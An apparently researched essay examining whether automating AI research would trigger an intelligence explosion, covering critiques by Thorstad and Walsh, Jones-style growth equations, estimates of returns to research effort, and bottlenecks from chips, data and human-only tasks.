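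It sounds implausible that computers are 33 million times as intelligent as they were in 1972, but calling that figure too high assumes there is a correct one, and there is none without a unit of intelligence. The increase in transistors amounts to 25 doublings. If every doubling adds one equal step of intelligence, computers are now 25 steps more intelligent. Walsh makes the general point that exponential growth becomes linear when measured on a logarithmic scale. A ratio also needs a zero point, and nobody knows how intelligent a chip was in 1972. If it was hardly intelligent at all, even 33 million times as much might not be very impressive.

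The performance records have the same problem. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so every 400 Elo points multiply a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. Programs gained 47 points a year after 2006, a rate that improves their odds tenfold about every eight and a half years. Their progress is therefore linear when measured in rating points but exponential when measured in odds.

The comparison is still a good objection to expecting an intelligence explosion just because hardware has grown exponentially. Thorstad says that people who expect this would have to explain what kind of intelligence has grown 33-million-fold and why so much of it has done so little. But the comparison doesn't show that intelligence has grown slowly, which Thorstad claims as his fifth reason. The lack of a unit for intelligence is an equal problem for those who expect an explosion, because "orders of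 magnitude more intelligent than humans" is also a ratio.

Chalmers also acknowledges that if his argument succeeds on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled measure. He wants to use only measures that fit our intuitions, but people's intuitions about intelligence far above the human level may differ. Measuring what an AI gets done is probably better. In his reply to critics, Chalmers imagines a being that could achieve in one second what the Manhattan Project achieved with hundreds of geniuses in five years. We don't need a unit of intelligence to see that such a being would be far beyond us, even if it thought no better than those geniuses did.

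### Where the tipping point lies

Walsh expects AI to surpass humans, and when he wrote, he thought this was 30 or 40 years away. He doubts only that it would then lead to an intelligence explosion. One of his objections is that human intelligence is not special, since it is one region on a spectrum that includes cockroaches and mice. Advocates of the hypothesis often leave it unclear whether AI has to pass the average person or the smartest person who ever lived before the explosion begins.

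Advocates can answer that humans are special because no other animal can design new intelligence. Walsh says this assumes the conclusion. People may be intelligent enough to build a superhuman AI that is still not intelligent enough to set off an intelligence explosion. The tipping point could then be well above human level. In that case, people would have to do much of the work of reaching it, and AI would advance beyond human level only as fast as ordinary research allowed.

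Chalmers notes that a system far below human level overall could also start the process if it was good enough at improving itself or designing other systems. AI that automated AI research before most other work would come close to this. Human researchers are only the clearest example so far of designers who might be able to build something more intelligent than themselves.

Another objection, which Walsh considers one of his strongest, is that being good at a task is different from being good at getting better at it. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, dramatically improved speech recognition, but people improved deep learning, not the speech recognition systems. People also find it much easier to learn a task than to get better at learning. The distinction still matters, but Walsh's example involved systems built for a single task. AI now writes most of the new code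 at Anthropic, by the company's own count, although this doesn't show how many of the ideas for better training come from AI.

Walsh also argues that speed alone isn't intelligence, that improvements may shrink with each generation, that intelligence may have natural limits, and that even exponential growth isn't enough to solve some computational problems. He is right about the computational problems, but people can't solve them either. An AI could fail at them and still be far better than any human at everything else.

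### Replies on difficulty and economic growth

One commenter on *Summary*, a forum post summarizing Thorstad's paper, accepts that each doubling of intelligence may be harder than the last but denies that progress must therefore slow down. The commenter argues that if AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises, each doubling will take less time than the one before.

Thorstad's own figure for chips is an eighteenfold rise in difficulty over 43 years. That period covers between 21 and 22 doublings, so each doubling took about 14 percent more effort than the previous one. Suppose that AI had been doing all the research, and that each doubling had made it more productive. The doublings would have sped up if its output had risen by more than 14 percent each time, and slowed down if it had risen by less. Falling research productivity therefore doesn't by itself determine whether progress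 would speed up or slow down, and Thorstad acknowledges that some models used to argue for the hypothesis already include it.

The same commenter thinks the strongest arguments are about economics rather than intelligence. If investment in AI research makes a researcher's year of work cheaper fast enough, the amount of research could grow hyperbolically, with a growth rate that keeps rising. This wouldn't prove that any AI was orders of magnitude smarter than a human, but AIs could together do orders of magnitude more intellectual work than people, which might have much the same practical effect.

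Proponents of the singularity hypothesis also dispute that the burden of proof is on them. David Roodman's analysis (2020) suggests that economic growth has been accelerating hyperbolically over the very long run. If so, expecting roughly the same pattern to continue isn't an extraordinary claim.

Thorstad's paper partly answers this, because it separates the singularity hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. Roodman's pattern could also break down, as von Foerster's did for population. But a long record of accelerating growth makes it harder to start by giving the hypothesis a very low probability. The record is weaker evidence on whether one lineage of AI would become vastly more intelligent, as the commenter admits.

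Another commenter on *Summary* asks why the growth has to be sustained, when a few days of explosion might be enough. The reply, which appears to be by Thorstad, returns to his comparison with population growth. It says that AI could also bring about a break in history through one or a few sudden leaps, but that these are harder to defend and that relying on them would mean abandoning the appeal to recursive self-improvement. The commenter responds that the break comes when humans are no longer the smartest agents in the world and no longer control their own future.

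They mostly disagree about what counts as a singularity. The commenter's version is more relevant to how long AI would stay near human level, because a short burst that took AI from the level of an average person to well above the best experts would end the human-level stage, even if growth then levelled off.

### What would test the premises

Researchers could test the proportionality thesis by giving successive models the same research problem, such as making a fixed training method more efficient, with the same computing power and time. If the thesis is true, better models should keep getting better results, by margins that don't shrink from one generation to the next. But no experiment can show how big a change must be to count as a break in history, or how low a probability the singularity hypothesis should start with.

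Recalcitrance can also be measured without a unit of intelligence, by recording how much research effort it takes to halve the computing needed for a given test score, and then how much the next halving takes. Walsh's tipping point would be the level of ability at which AI's help starts to shorten the time to each new model, after allowing for any extra people, money and chips. If models that get better at AI research don't get better at other kinds of work, an explosion might be confined to a few fields.

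Any such test would share the weakness that Thorstad found in the Turing example, because it would cover only a few generations and the easy discoveries might run out later. Reaching superintelligence could take dozens of generations, and nobody can measure those in advance. But AI might leave human level within the first few, so measurements near that level could be much more useful for estimating how long AI would stay there than how far it would eventually go.

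## When self-improvement speeds up and when it slows down

When AI takes over AI research, better AI speeds up progress by adding research labour. But each improvement also uses up some of the easier ideas, which slows progress down. Economists use an equation to compare these two effects, and most recent models of an intelligence explosion start from it.

### The growth equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the equation in 1995 to describe productivity in a whole economy. The AI version describes growth in software quality, usually measured by how little computing power a model needs to reach a given performance. If a 2025 model needs a third of the computing power to match a 2024 model, software quality has tripled. This measures efficiency, not intelligence. Ord points out that a growth model based on it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, and that nobody has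 yet modelled an explosion of intelligence.

In words, the speed at which software improves depends on how much research labour is at work and on how good the software already is. In symbols:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is software quality, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and E is research labour. The exponent λ describes the gain from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a research team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

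Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the proportional improvement per year:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If the number of human researchers is fixed and β is above zero, the growth rate falls as the software improves. A company has to keep adding researchers to hold the growth rate steady, and AI companies have done so. OpenAI's staff, for example, has grown about 2.3-fold a year since late 2022.

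### What full automation changes

Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labour no longer depends on hiring. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, or E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

growth rate = c × A^(λ−β)

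As software improves, its percentage growth rate rises if λ is larger than β, falls if λ is smaller, and stays constant if they are equal. Researchers usually compare the two using the ratio r = λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort. With research fully automated and no other bottleneck, progress speeds up if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The ratio r is the number of times software quality doubles, over the long run, each time research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the effort makes software four times as good, so the same chips can run four times as many AI researchers. If r is 0.5, software gets only about 1.4 times as good, and the larger workforce isn't enough to double the effort again.

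In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reply to Good that an intelligence explosion may not follow even if AI does all the research, because ideas may get harder to find too quickly.

The step E = kA is exact only if A measures how efficiently AI runs. If A instead measures how efficiently AI is trained, better software produces a more capable model rather than more copies of the same one. The equation then holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to that capability. Chan and colleagues admit that this assumption is questionable, and nearly all the available estimates of r for AI are based on training efficiency.

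In Ord's paper, r stands for the whole exponent 1+λ−β, not the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because they are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but if λ is 1 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.5.

### Ideas do get harder to find

The best-known evidence on β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020). *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) re-examines its data for the United States. Between 1948 and 2014, productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) grew by 1.41 percent a year, while research input grew by 5.15 percent a year. Over the whole period, research input grew nearly thirtyfold, but productivity grew only about 2.5-fold.

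When research input and its results both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of the results divided by the growth rate of the input. For US productivity, this gives 1.41 ÷ 5.15, or about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues used a slightly different method and got a β of about 3.1, assuming λ is 1, which makes r about 0.32. If AI research had returns this low, automating it would not make progress accelerate.

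Returns to research look much higher for computer chips, even though ideas for improving them have also become harder to find. On Thorstad's figures, research effort doubled a little over four times while the number of transistors doubled more than 21 times. That makes r, the number of output doublings per doubling of research effort, about 5, roughly sixteen times the figure for the US economy.

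The estimate of 0.32 for the US economy is shaky, however. Bloom and colleagues estimated research input by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college graduates. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the growth equation to these data, they could not rule out that λ was zero, which would mean the measured research had no effect on productivity. The estimate depends on assuming that it had some effect. Chan and colleagues add that the input includes money for equipment as well as labour. An intelligence explosion with a fixed stock of chips would depend on labour alone, for which r is lower.

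### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, estimated r for three subfields of AI: computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research labour by the number of papers published each year, as listed in OpenAlex, a database of academic work, though Chan and colleagues describe the measure as the number of authors. They measured software progress using earlier estimates of how fast training had become more efficient, which gave only one average growth rate per subfield. They then started with a wide range of values for λ and β and used Bayesian inference to find which combinations fitted the data.

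Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9, so all three point to acceleration. Language models have the highest estimate, at 1.89, and the only 90 percent interval that lies entirely above 1, from 1.069 to 3.212. Computer vision has a central estimate of 1.26 and an interval from 0.727 to 2.094, and the interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.380 to 2.708.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research input, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing. Software efficiency had grown about threefold a year, staff 2.3-fold and spending on computing 3.7-fold. If computing counts for two-thirds of the input, r comes to about 0.96. The new measure lowered the estimate for language models from well above the threshold to just below it.

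*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) relies mainly on the computing power needed to run models, which determines how many AI researchers a given number of chips can support. Its main source is the fall in the computing power that open models need to reach a fixed score on GPQA Diamond. Combined with three estimates based on training, this gives efficiency growth of about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.92 on a logarithmic scale. Research staff grew by 0.86 a year on the same scale. Dividing 0.92 by 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

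Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and 49 percent led to an explosion. In this model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli warns that 49 percent isn't the probability of an explosion, because the result depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The growth rate of efficiency mattered most. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth led to an explosion, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

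Other estimates of r vary just as much. In Tadepalli's comparison, Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives a range from 1 to 4, while Erdil and colleagues estimate 0.83 for computer chess, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.12. The chess estimate deserves more attention than it gets because it uses the open-source program Stockfish, whose ratings provide a detailed record of progress from 2013 to 2024. The estimates for language models depend on a single average growth rate. So r is probably below 1 in the field with the best record of progress, and the highest central estimate comes from much thinner data in the field closest to today's AI. Chess programs may be a poor guide to language models, but the estimates for language models aren't precise enough to show whether this is so.

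### Why r may be higher or lower than it looks

The estimates may be too high because researchers had far more computing power every year while making these improvements. Some of the gains credited to research labour may have come from the extra computing power. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which saves a lot of computing in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. If the stock of chips had stayed fixed, researchers might have gained much less from inventing it.

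On the other hand, most estimates count only improvements to a model's main training run and leave out later gains from further training or better tools. Including those gains would raise the measured growth of software and therefore r.

Counting papers or authors could bias r either way. Language models use residual connections, which owe a lot to work in computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed them there. The direction of the bias depends on whether the number of missing researchers grew faster or more slowly than the number counted. Ho and Whitfill think academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, adding academics to the company-based measure would lower the estimated growth of research input and raise r. But they also say that ideas from outside the companies may be much less useful, since nobody knows whether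 they will work at the scale of the largest models.

Fairly small errors of this kind can change whether self-improvement is predicted to speed up or slow down. If software quality triples every year while research labour doubles, r is about 1.6. If research labour actually grew by only 50 percent a year, r would be about 2.7. If instead half of the software growth (on a logarithmic scale) came from extra computing power, r would be about 0.8, and full automation would lead to a slowdown.

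The equation also may not hold when research labour grows very quickly. Economists have checked it against growth of a few percent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion could multiply the research workforce many times within months. The equation sets no limit on how much research people or AIs can do in parallel, so it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill regard this as a serious flaw, because researchers have to wait for experiments to finish and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

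### How quickly progress could accelerate

Chan and colleagues calculate what the estimates would imply if research were fully automated and r stayed the same. Averaged over the three subfields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), or A^0.39. Each doubling of software quality therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76 percent as long as the one before.

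They assume that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is one recent estimate of the current pace. The second then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the ninth only half a month. After nine doublings, progress is slightly more than ten times as fast as at the start. The total time is:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

At that point, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

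The same sum over infinitely many doublings comes to only about 19 months, so the equation has a finite-time singularity two months after progress reaches ten times its present speed. No real process could follow the equation that far. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits, but nobody knows how much progress would happen before then.

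The speed-up also depends on how long the first doubling takes. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing needed to match the 2019 model GPT-2 on a basic measure of text prediction fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. If the first doubling in the example took nine months instead of 4.5, every later one would also take twice as long, and progress would need almost three years to become ten times faster. But the example leaves out any sudden jump in speed from replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI ones, which would shorten the first doubling.

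A bigger problem is the value of λ. If λ is 1.40, doubling the number of researchers makes progress more than 2.6 times as fast, even though the researchers should get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic and say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β well separately. They hope only that the ratio of the two is about right.

Erdil and colleagues explain why the ratio r is easier to estimate than λ and β separately. If software quality triples every year while research labour doubles, r must be about 1.6. But λ could be 1 and β 0.63, or λ could be 0.4 and β 0.25, and either pair would fit the same steady growth. Separating them requires periods when research labour grew unusually fast or slowly. For US productivity, research input and output rose so closely together that 67 years of data contain only about as much information on the separate exponents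 as three independent observations.

How quickly self-improvement accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β, which the data don't show. The table applies the method of Chan and colleagues to several pairs of values, assuming in each case that the first doubling takes 4.5 months. Nine doublings make software about 500 times as efficient.

| r | λ | β | Length of each doubling compared with the one before | Time for nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times faster |
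|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 76% | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 82% | 21 months | 23 months |
| 1.25 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 95% | 33 months | 6 years |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% | 41 months | never |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 119% | 7 years | never |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 200% | 192 years | never |

Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same delays the tenfold speed by only about six months. But reaching it now takes twelve doublings of software efficiency, an improvement of about 4,000 times instead of 500. The values with a λ of 0.4 come from *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation would affect the economy. With those values, progress would still accelerate, but it would become ten times faster only after software had improved by a factor of several trillion, and software could easily reach a limit before then. An r above 1 is therefore not enough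 for an intelligence explosion in any practical sense, because the acceleration may be too gentle to compress years of progress into months.

### Slowing down is not stopping

Chan and colleagues write that AI progress "fades over time" when r is below 1, and Ho and Whitfill say that the feedback loop "fizzles out". Both phrases describe a falling growth rate, where each doubling takes longer than the last. Although they make it sound as though AI would stop improving, AI would still be improving AI, and the equation puts no upper limit on software quality.

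The strength of the slowdown depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. Ord explains that software quality grows linearly if the exponent is 0, and faster than linearly but slower than exponentially if it is between 0 and 1. In the table, an r of 0.5 gives an exponent of 0, so software gains the same absolute amount every year. An r of 0.8 gives an exponent of 0.75, so the yearly gain keeps rising but is a shrinking percentage of the total.

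Human level has no special place in the equation. Low returns would keep AI there only if they slowed progress so much that the next noticeable gain in ability took decades. Suppose AI takes over all AI research just as it reaches human level, and the first doubling again takes 4.5 months. With the λ and β of Chan and colleagues, the first tenfold gain in efficiency would take 11 months and the next less than five months. With an r of 0.8, the first would take about a year and a half and the next nearly three years. With an r of 0.5, the first would take about three and a half years and the next about 34 years.

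The value of r therefore affects the first tenfold gain much less than later ones. If a tenfold gain were enough to take AI clearly beyond human level, AI would get there within a few years in all three cases, even though only one is an intelligence explosion.

The conclusion changes if a noticeable gain in ability requires much larger gains in efficiency. At an r of 0.8, a millionfold gain in efficiency would take about sixty years, long enough for people to live most of their lives alongside AI of roughly human ability. Nobody knows how much more efficient software must become for a human-level AI to become clearly better than people. That amount may matter as much as r for estimating how long AI would stay near human level.

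All these times also assume a fixed stock of chips. If companies kept buying more and better ones, AI could continue to improve quickly even as software progress slowed.

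## Whether computing power, data or human-only tasks would hold progress back

The growth equation treats labour as the only input to research. But AI research also needs chips to run experiments, data to train models and, for now, people to do the tasks AI can't. Automating research would multiply the labour without adding chips, data or people. An input is a bottleneck if AI labour can't replace it and its scarcity limits research as a whole.

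### Substitutes and complements

Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and enough computing power for 1,000 experiments a month. AI then raises its research labour to the equivalent of 100,000 researchers, but the company has no more chips than before. If every idea needs its own experiment, the company still tests 1,000 ideas a month and the extra labour is useless. Economists would call labour and computing power perfect complements in this case. If careful thought can replace an experiment, the two are substitutes, and research speeds up a great deal.

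The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures where a case lies between these extremes. It is the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of computing power to researchers when their relative price changes by 1 percent. If σ is 2 and computing power becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, the company uses about 2 percent more computing power per researcher. Inputs count as substitutes if σ is above 1 and as complements if it is below 1.

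A standard formula for research effort F, in which computing power K and labour L have equal weight, is:

F = (½K^s + ½L^s)^(1/s), where s = (σ−1)/σ

If K and L both start at 1 and K stays there, effort rises as follows. (When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

| σ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
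| 0 (perfect complements) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50 | 5,000 |

Below 1, adding labour can raise effort only up to a ceiling. At 0.5, that ceiling is twice the starting effort, and a hundredfold rise in labour comes very close to it.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive how the condition for an explosion with a fixed stock of chips depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one that r, the returns to research effort, must exceed 1. If σ is below 1, ideas must get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then set off an explosion without any AI.

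If σ is exactly 1 and the number of chips is fixed, r has to be multiplied by labour's share of the research input, because only labour can grow. The r of 0.96 estimated from OpenAI's staff and spending was based on computing making up two-thirds of the input. Labour's share would then be one-third, and r would fall to 0.32.

### What AI companies' spending suggests

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, covering 2014 to 2024. They compared the price of labour relative to computing with the amount of research computing per employee. As computing became far cheaper relative to staff, companies used far more of it per employee. This gives a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. With the equal weights used in the table, a hundredfold rise in labour would produce about 35 times the research effort.

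They then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. The relevant input is then the number of such experiments a company can afford, measured as its research computing divided by its training computing. Training runs grew so much that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments instead of switching to staff, as expected if experiments and staff were complements. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so extra labour without extra experiments would achieve almost nothing.

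The second estimate deserves little confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's figure that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. Using the wrong ratio would not distort the estimate if the true ratio had never changed, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it has.

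The first estimate also depends heavily on the data and method used. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of computing differently. They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, and the ceiling appears at values below 1. It is also too close to 1 to tell from the data whether the true value is above or below 1.

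### Ways round a shortage of chips

Researchers could run more experiments on the same chips by making each experiment smaller. If results from runs a thousandth the size of the largest one reliably carried over to that scale, a company could run a thousand times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that this one-time gain would raise the limit on experiments but not remove it. Removing it would require AI to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

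Some extrapolation of this kind already works. Chan and colleagues cite research on scaling laws, formulas that predict a large model's performance from that of much smaller ones. But small experiments may miss what matters at the largest scale, and there are no good data on the method's limits.

Chan and colleagues also suggest that software progress could reduce the computing each experiment needs, that researchers could move to methods that need less computing, and that some advances might need no experiments at all. The first would help only if experiments came to need less computing relative to the training runs they are meant to inform. As Chan and colleagues say in a note on Whitfill and Wu's analysis, a more efficient algorithm makes the largest training runs more efficient by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't change.

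A company could test this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour to make the trial cheaper, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

### Improvements that work only at large scale

A fixed stock of chips could also reduce the value of new algorithms. By one widely used estimate, better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of this gain by removing individual improvements from small models and retraining them. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Other improvements described in the literature contributed less than a further factor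 of ten, so the total gain for small models was less than 100-fold.

Much of the missing gain came from improvements that help large models far more than small ones. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older design for language models. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest standard of text prediction, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. At the scale of training runs in 2017, the gap was about 77-fold. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together account for 91 percent of the gains at the 2025 frontier, according to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary from the team's laboratory, MIT FutureTech.

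Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* examines what the team's projections imply. With the computing power developers actually used, efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With training runs held at a small fixed size, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the growth, which would also halve r. Even the highest central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to just below 1.

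That comparison probably exaggerates the problem, because it holds training runs at a size far below today's. A company that stopped adding chips now would keep the full benefit of the transformer at its present scale. It would miss only the future improvements that need larger runs, and nobody knows how many there will be.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a simple model. In this model, capability is the quality of the algorithms multiplied by computing power, but quality counts only up to the amount of computing available. With 100 units of computing, raising quality from 10 to 100 would raise capability tenfold, but any further improvement would do nothing until the company bought more chips. They also offer a more hopeful reading of the evidence, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large scales because growing computing power made those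 worth finding. If computing power stopped growing, people or AIs might look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent.

A shortage of chips would probably slow AI down near human level rather than stop it there. If σ is zero and the chips stay fixed, automation adds nothing to research effort, but software would still improve at the rate that today's effort allows. If β is also 1, software would follow the same path as in the earlier example with an r of 0.5, where the second tenfold gain in efficiency took about 34 years. Only a limit like the one in Cunningham and colleagues' worst case would halt progress completely, and progress would resume when more chips arrived. According to an estimate they cite, the world's AI computing capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so even strict complements would allow progress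 to continue at something like its recent pace.

### Where data would run short

AI developers have relied heavily on text from the internet. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are.

Researchers disagree about how much a data shortage would matter. Cunningham and colleagues report Beren Millidge's argument that most apparent algorithmic progress is progress in data, including better filtering of text and the material that companies buy at great expense for later stages of training. Filtering looks like a one-time gain, but AI may be able to produce much of the later training material itself. Cunningham and colleagues contrast Millidge's argument with a 2024 analysis which concluded that most new algorithms let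 a model learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage would be less serious.

Models can learn without human examples when a computer can check their answers, and Chan and colleagues think this is largely true of AI research. An AI agent can change a training method, run it and see whether the new model learns faster. But each test uses computing power, so progress would depend less on human data and more on the supply of chips.

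A shortage of data could hold back some abilities much more than others, because fields such as biology may still have to wait for slow laboratory experiments. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help AI find better algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. Self-improvement needs only the narrow ones, so AI could become far better than people at optimising code while staying close to human level in work where evidence arrives slowly. This gap might not last, since an AI that was good at finding algorithms could discover a way to learn from much less data, which would also help in the fields where data is scarce.

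Even without such a discovery, a shortage of data would slow progress rather than end it, because laboratories would keep producing results for AI to learn from. But AI could take many years to pass the best human specialists in the fields with the slowest feedback. If human-level AI must match people at nearly everything, those years would count as part of the human-level stage.

### Tasks that only people can do

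If AI did nine-tenths of research tasks instantly and people did the rest, research would go only ten times as fast. That limit would be higher if extra work on some tasks could partly make up for a lack of work on others.

Tadepalli builds this kind of limit into a model of AI research. The usual growth equation counts research labour as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work that AI gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. The elasticity σ now describes how well work on one task can replace work on another. With unlimited AI labour, research effort could rise no higher than:

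human effort × (1 ÷ human-only share of tasks)^(1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model. The limit is then about six times human effort when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do nine-tenths. Cheaper AI labour can bring research closer to the limit, but only AI that can do more of the tasks can raise it. Greater capability isn't enough by itself, because if the same chips still ran the same number of AI workers, those workers would have to divide their time among more tasks.

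An intelligence explosion in this model requires two returns to exceed 1:

efficiency returns = growth rate of efficiency ÷ growth rate of research labour

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share shrinks ÷ ((1−σ) × growth rate of research labour)

The smaller of the two determines whether progress eventually speeds up or slows down, because a surplus in one can't make up for a shortfall in the other.

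Nobody has published a full list of AI research tasks showing which of them AI can do, so Tadepalli estimates capability from METR's time horizons. Since 2023 the horizon has doubled every 131 days, a growth rate of 1.93 a year on a logarithmic scale. Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of this growth to software and the rest to more computing power. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the remaining human-only work, which corresponds to a factor of 1.31 in the formula. Research labour grew by 0.86 a year, so:

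capability returns = (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) ÷ (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The efficiency figure is 1.07, Tadepalli's estimate of r given earlier. On these figures, the number of tasks AI can do is growing easily fast enough for an explosion, while AI labour is getting cheaper only just fast enough. The efficiency figure was lower than the capability figure in 80 percent of the simulations. In 37 percent, only capability grew fast enough for an explosion, and in 7 percent only efficiency did. However, the range for capability is very wide, with a 95 percent interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

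The capability estimate also assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. But some short tasks might be hard to automate. For example, deciding which research idea to pursue might take an experienced scientist an hour and still be beyond an AI that could finish a week of programming. Cunningham and colleagues mention this kind of "taste" as a possible human bottleneck. They also describe a METR experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, much sooner than the returns to spending on human labour did.

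Even on tasks AI can do, it may be able to improve only part of the process. If half the cost of training comes from a step AI can improve and half from one it can't, eliminating the first half only doubles efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part accounts for most of the remaining cost.

In Tadepalli's model, 49 percent of simulations end in an explosion. But the model leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which is the bottleneck Whitfill and Wu studied. Including it could only make an explosion less likely.

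Tasks that only people can do would slow AI progress most while AI was still approaching human level. An AI that matched capable researchers across all of AI research would, by definition, leave no such tasks in that field. If it matched them in most tasks but not all, people would keep doing the rest as they do now, so progress would continue, though perhaps without much acceleration.

### Feedback through hardware and the wider economy

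AI could also relieve some bottlenecks by helping to design better chips and by earning the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field makes research in others more productive, and higher output pays for further research. These feedback loops run through software, hardware and technology in general. According to *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about the model, growth becomes explosive if each dollar the economy spends on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar of output.

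The loops can accelerate growth together even if each is too weak to do so alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' version, the loops' strengths add up, and growth accelerates if the total is above 1. A software loop with a strength of 0.7 would fade on its own, but adding economic loops with a combined strength of 0.4 would make growth accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues ran a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which software research is fully automated but only 5 percent of the work in other sectors is. It reaches a finite-time singularity within six years. As with the earlier growth equation, no real economy could reach that point, but the result shows how much a little automation in other sectors can add. Bottlenecks don't change the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough, a condition close to Tadepalli's requirement for capability.

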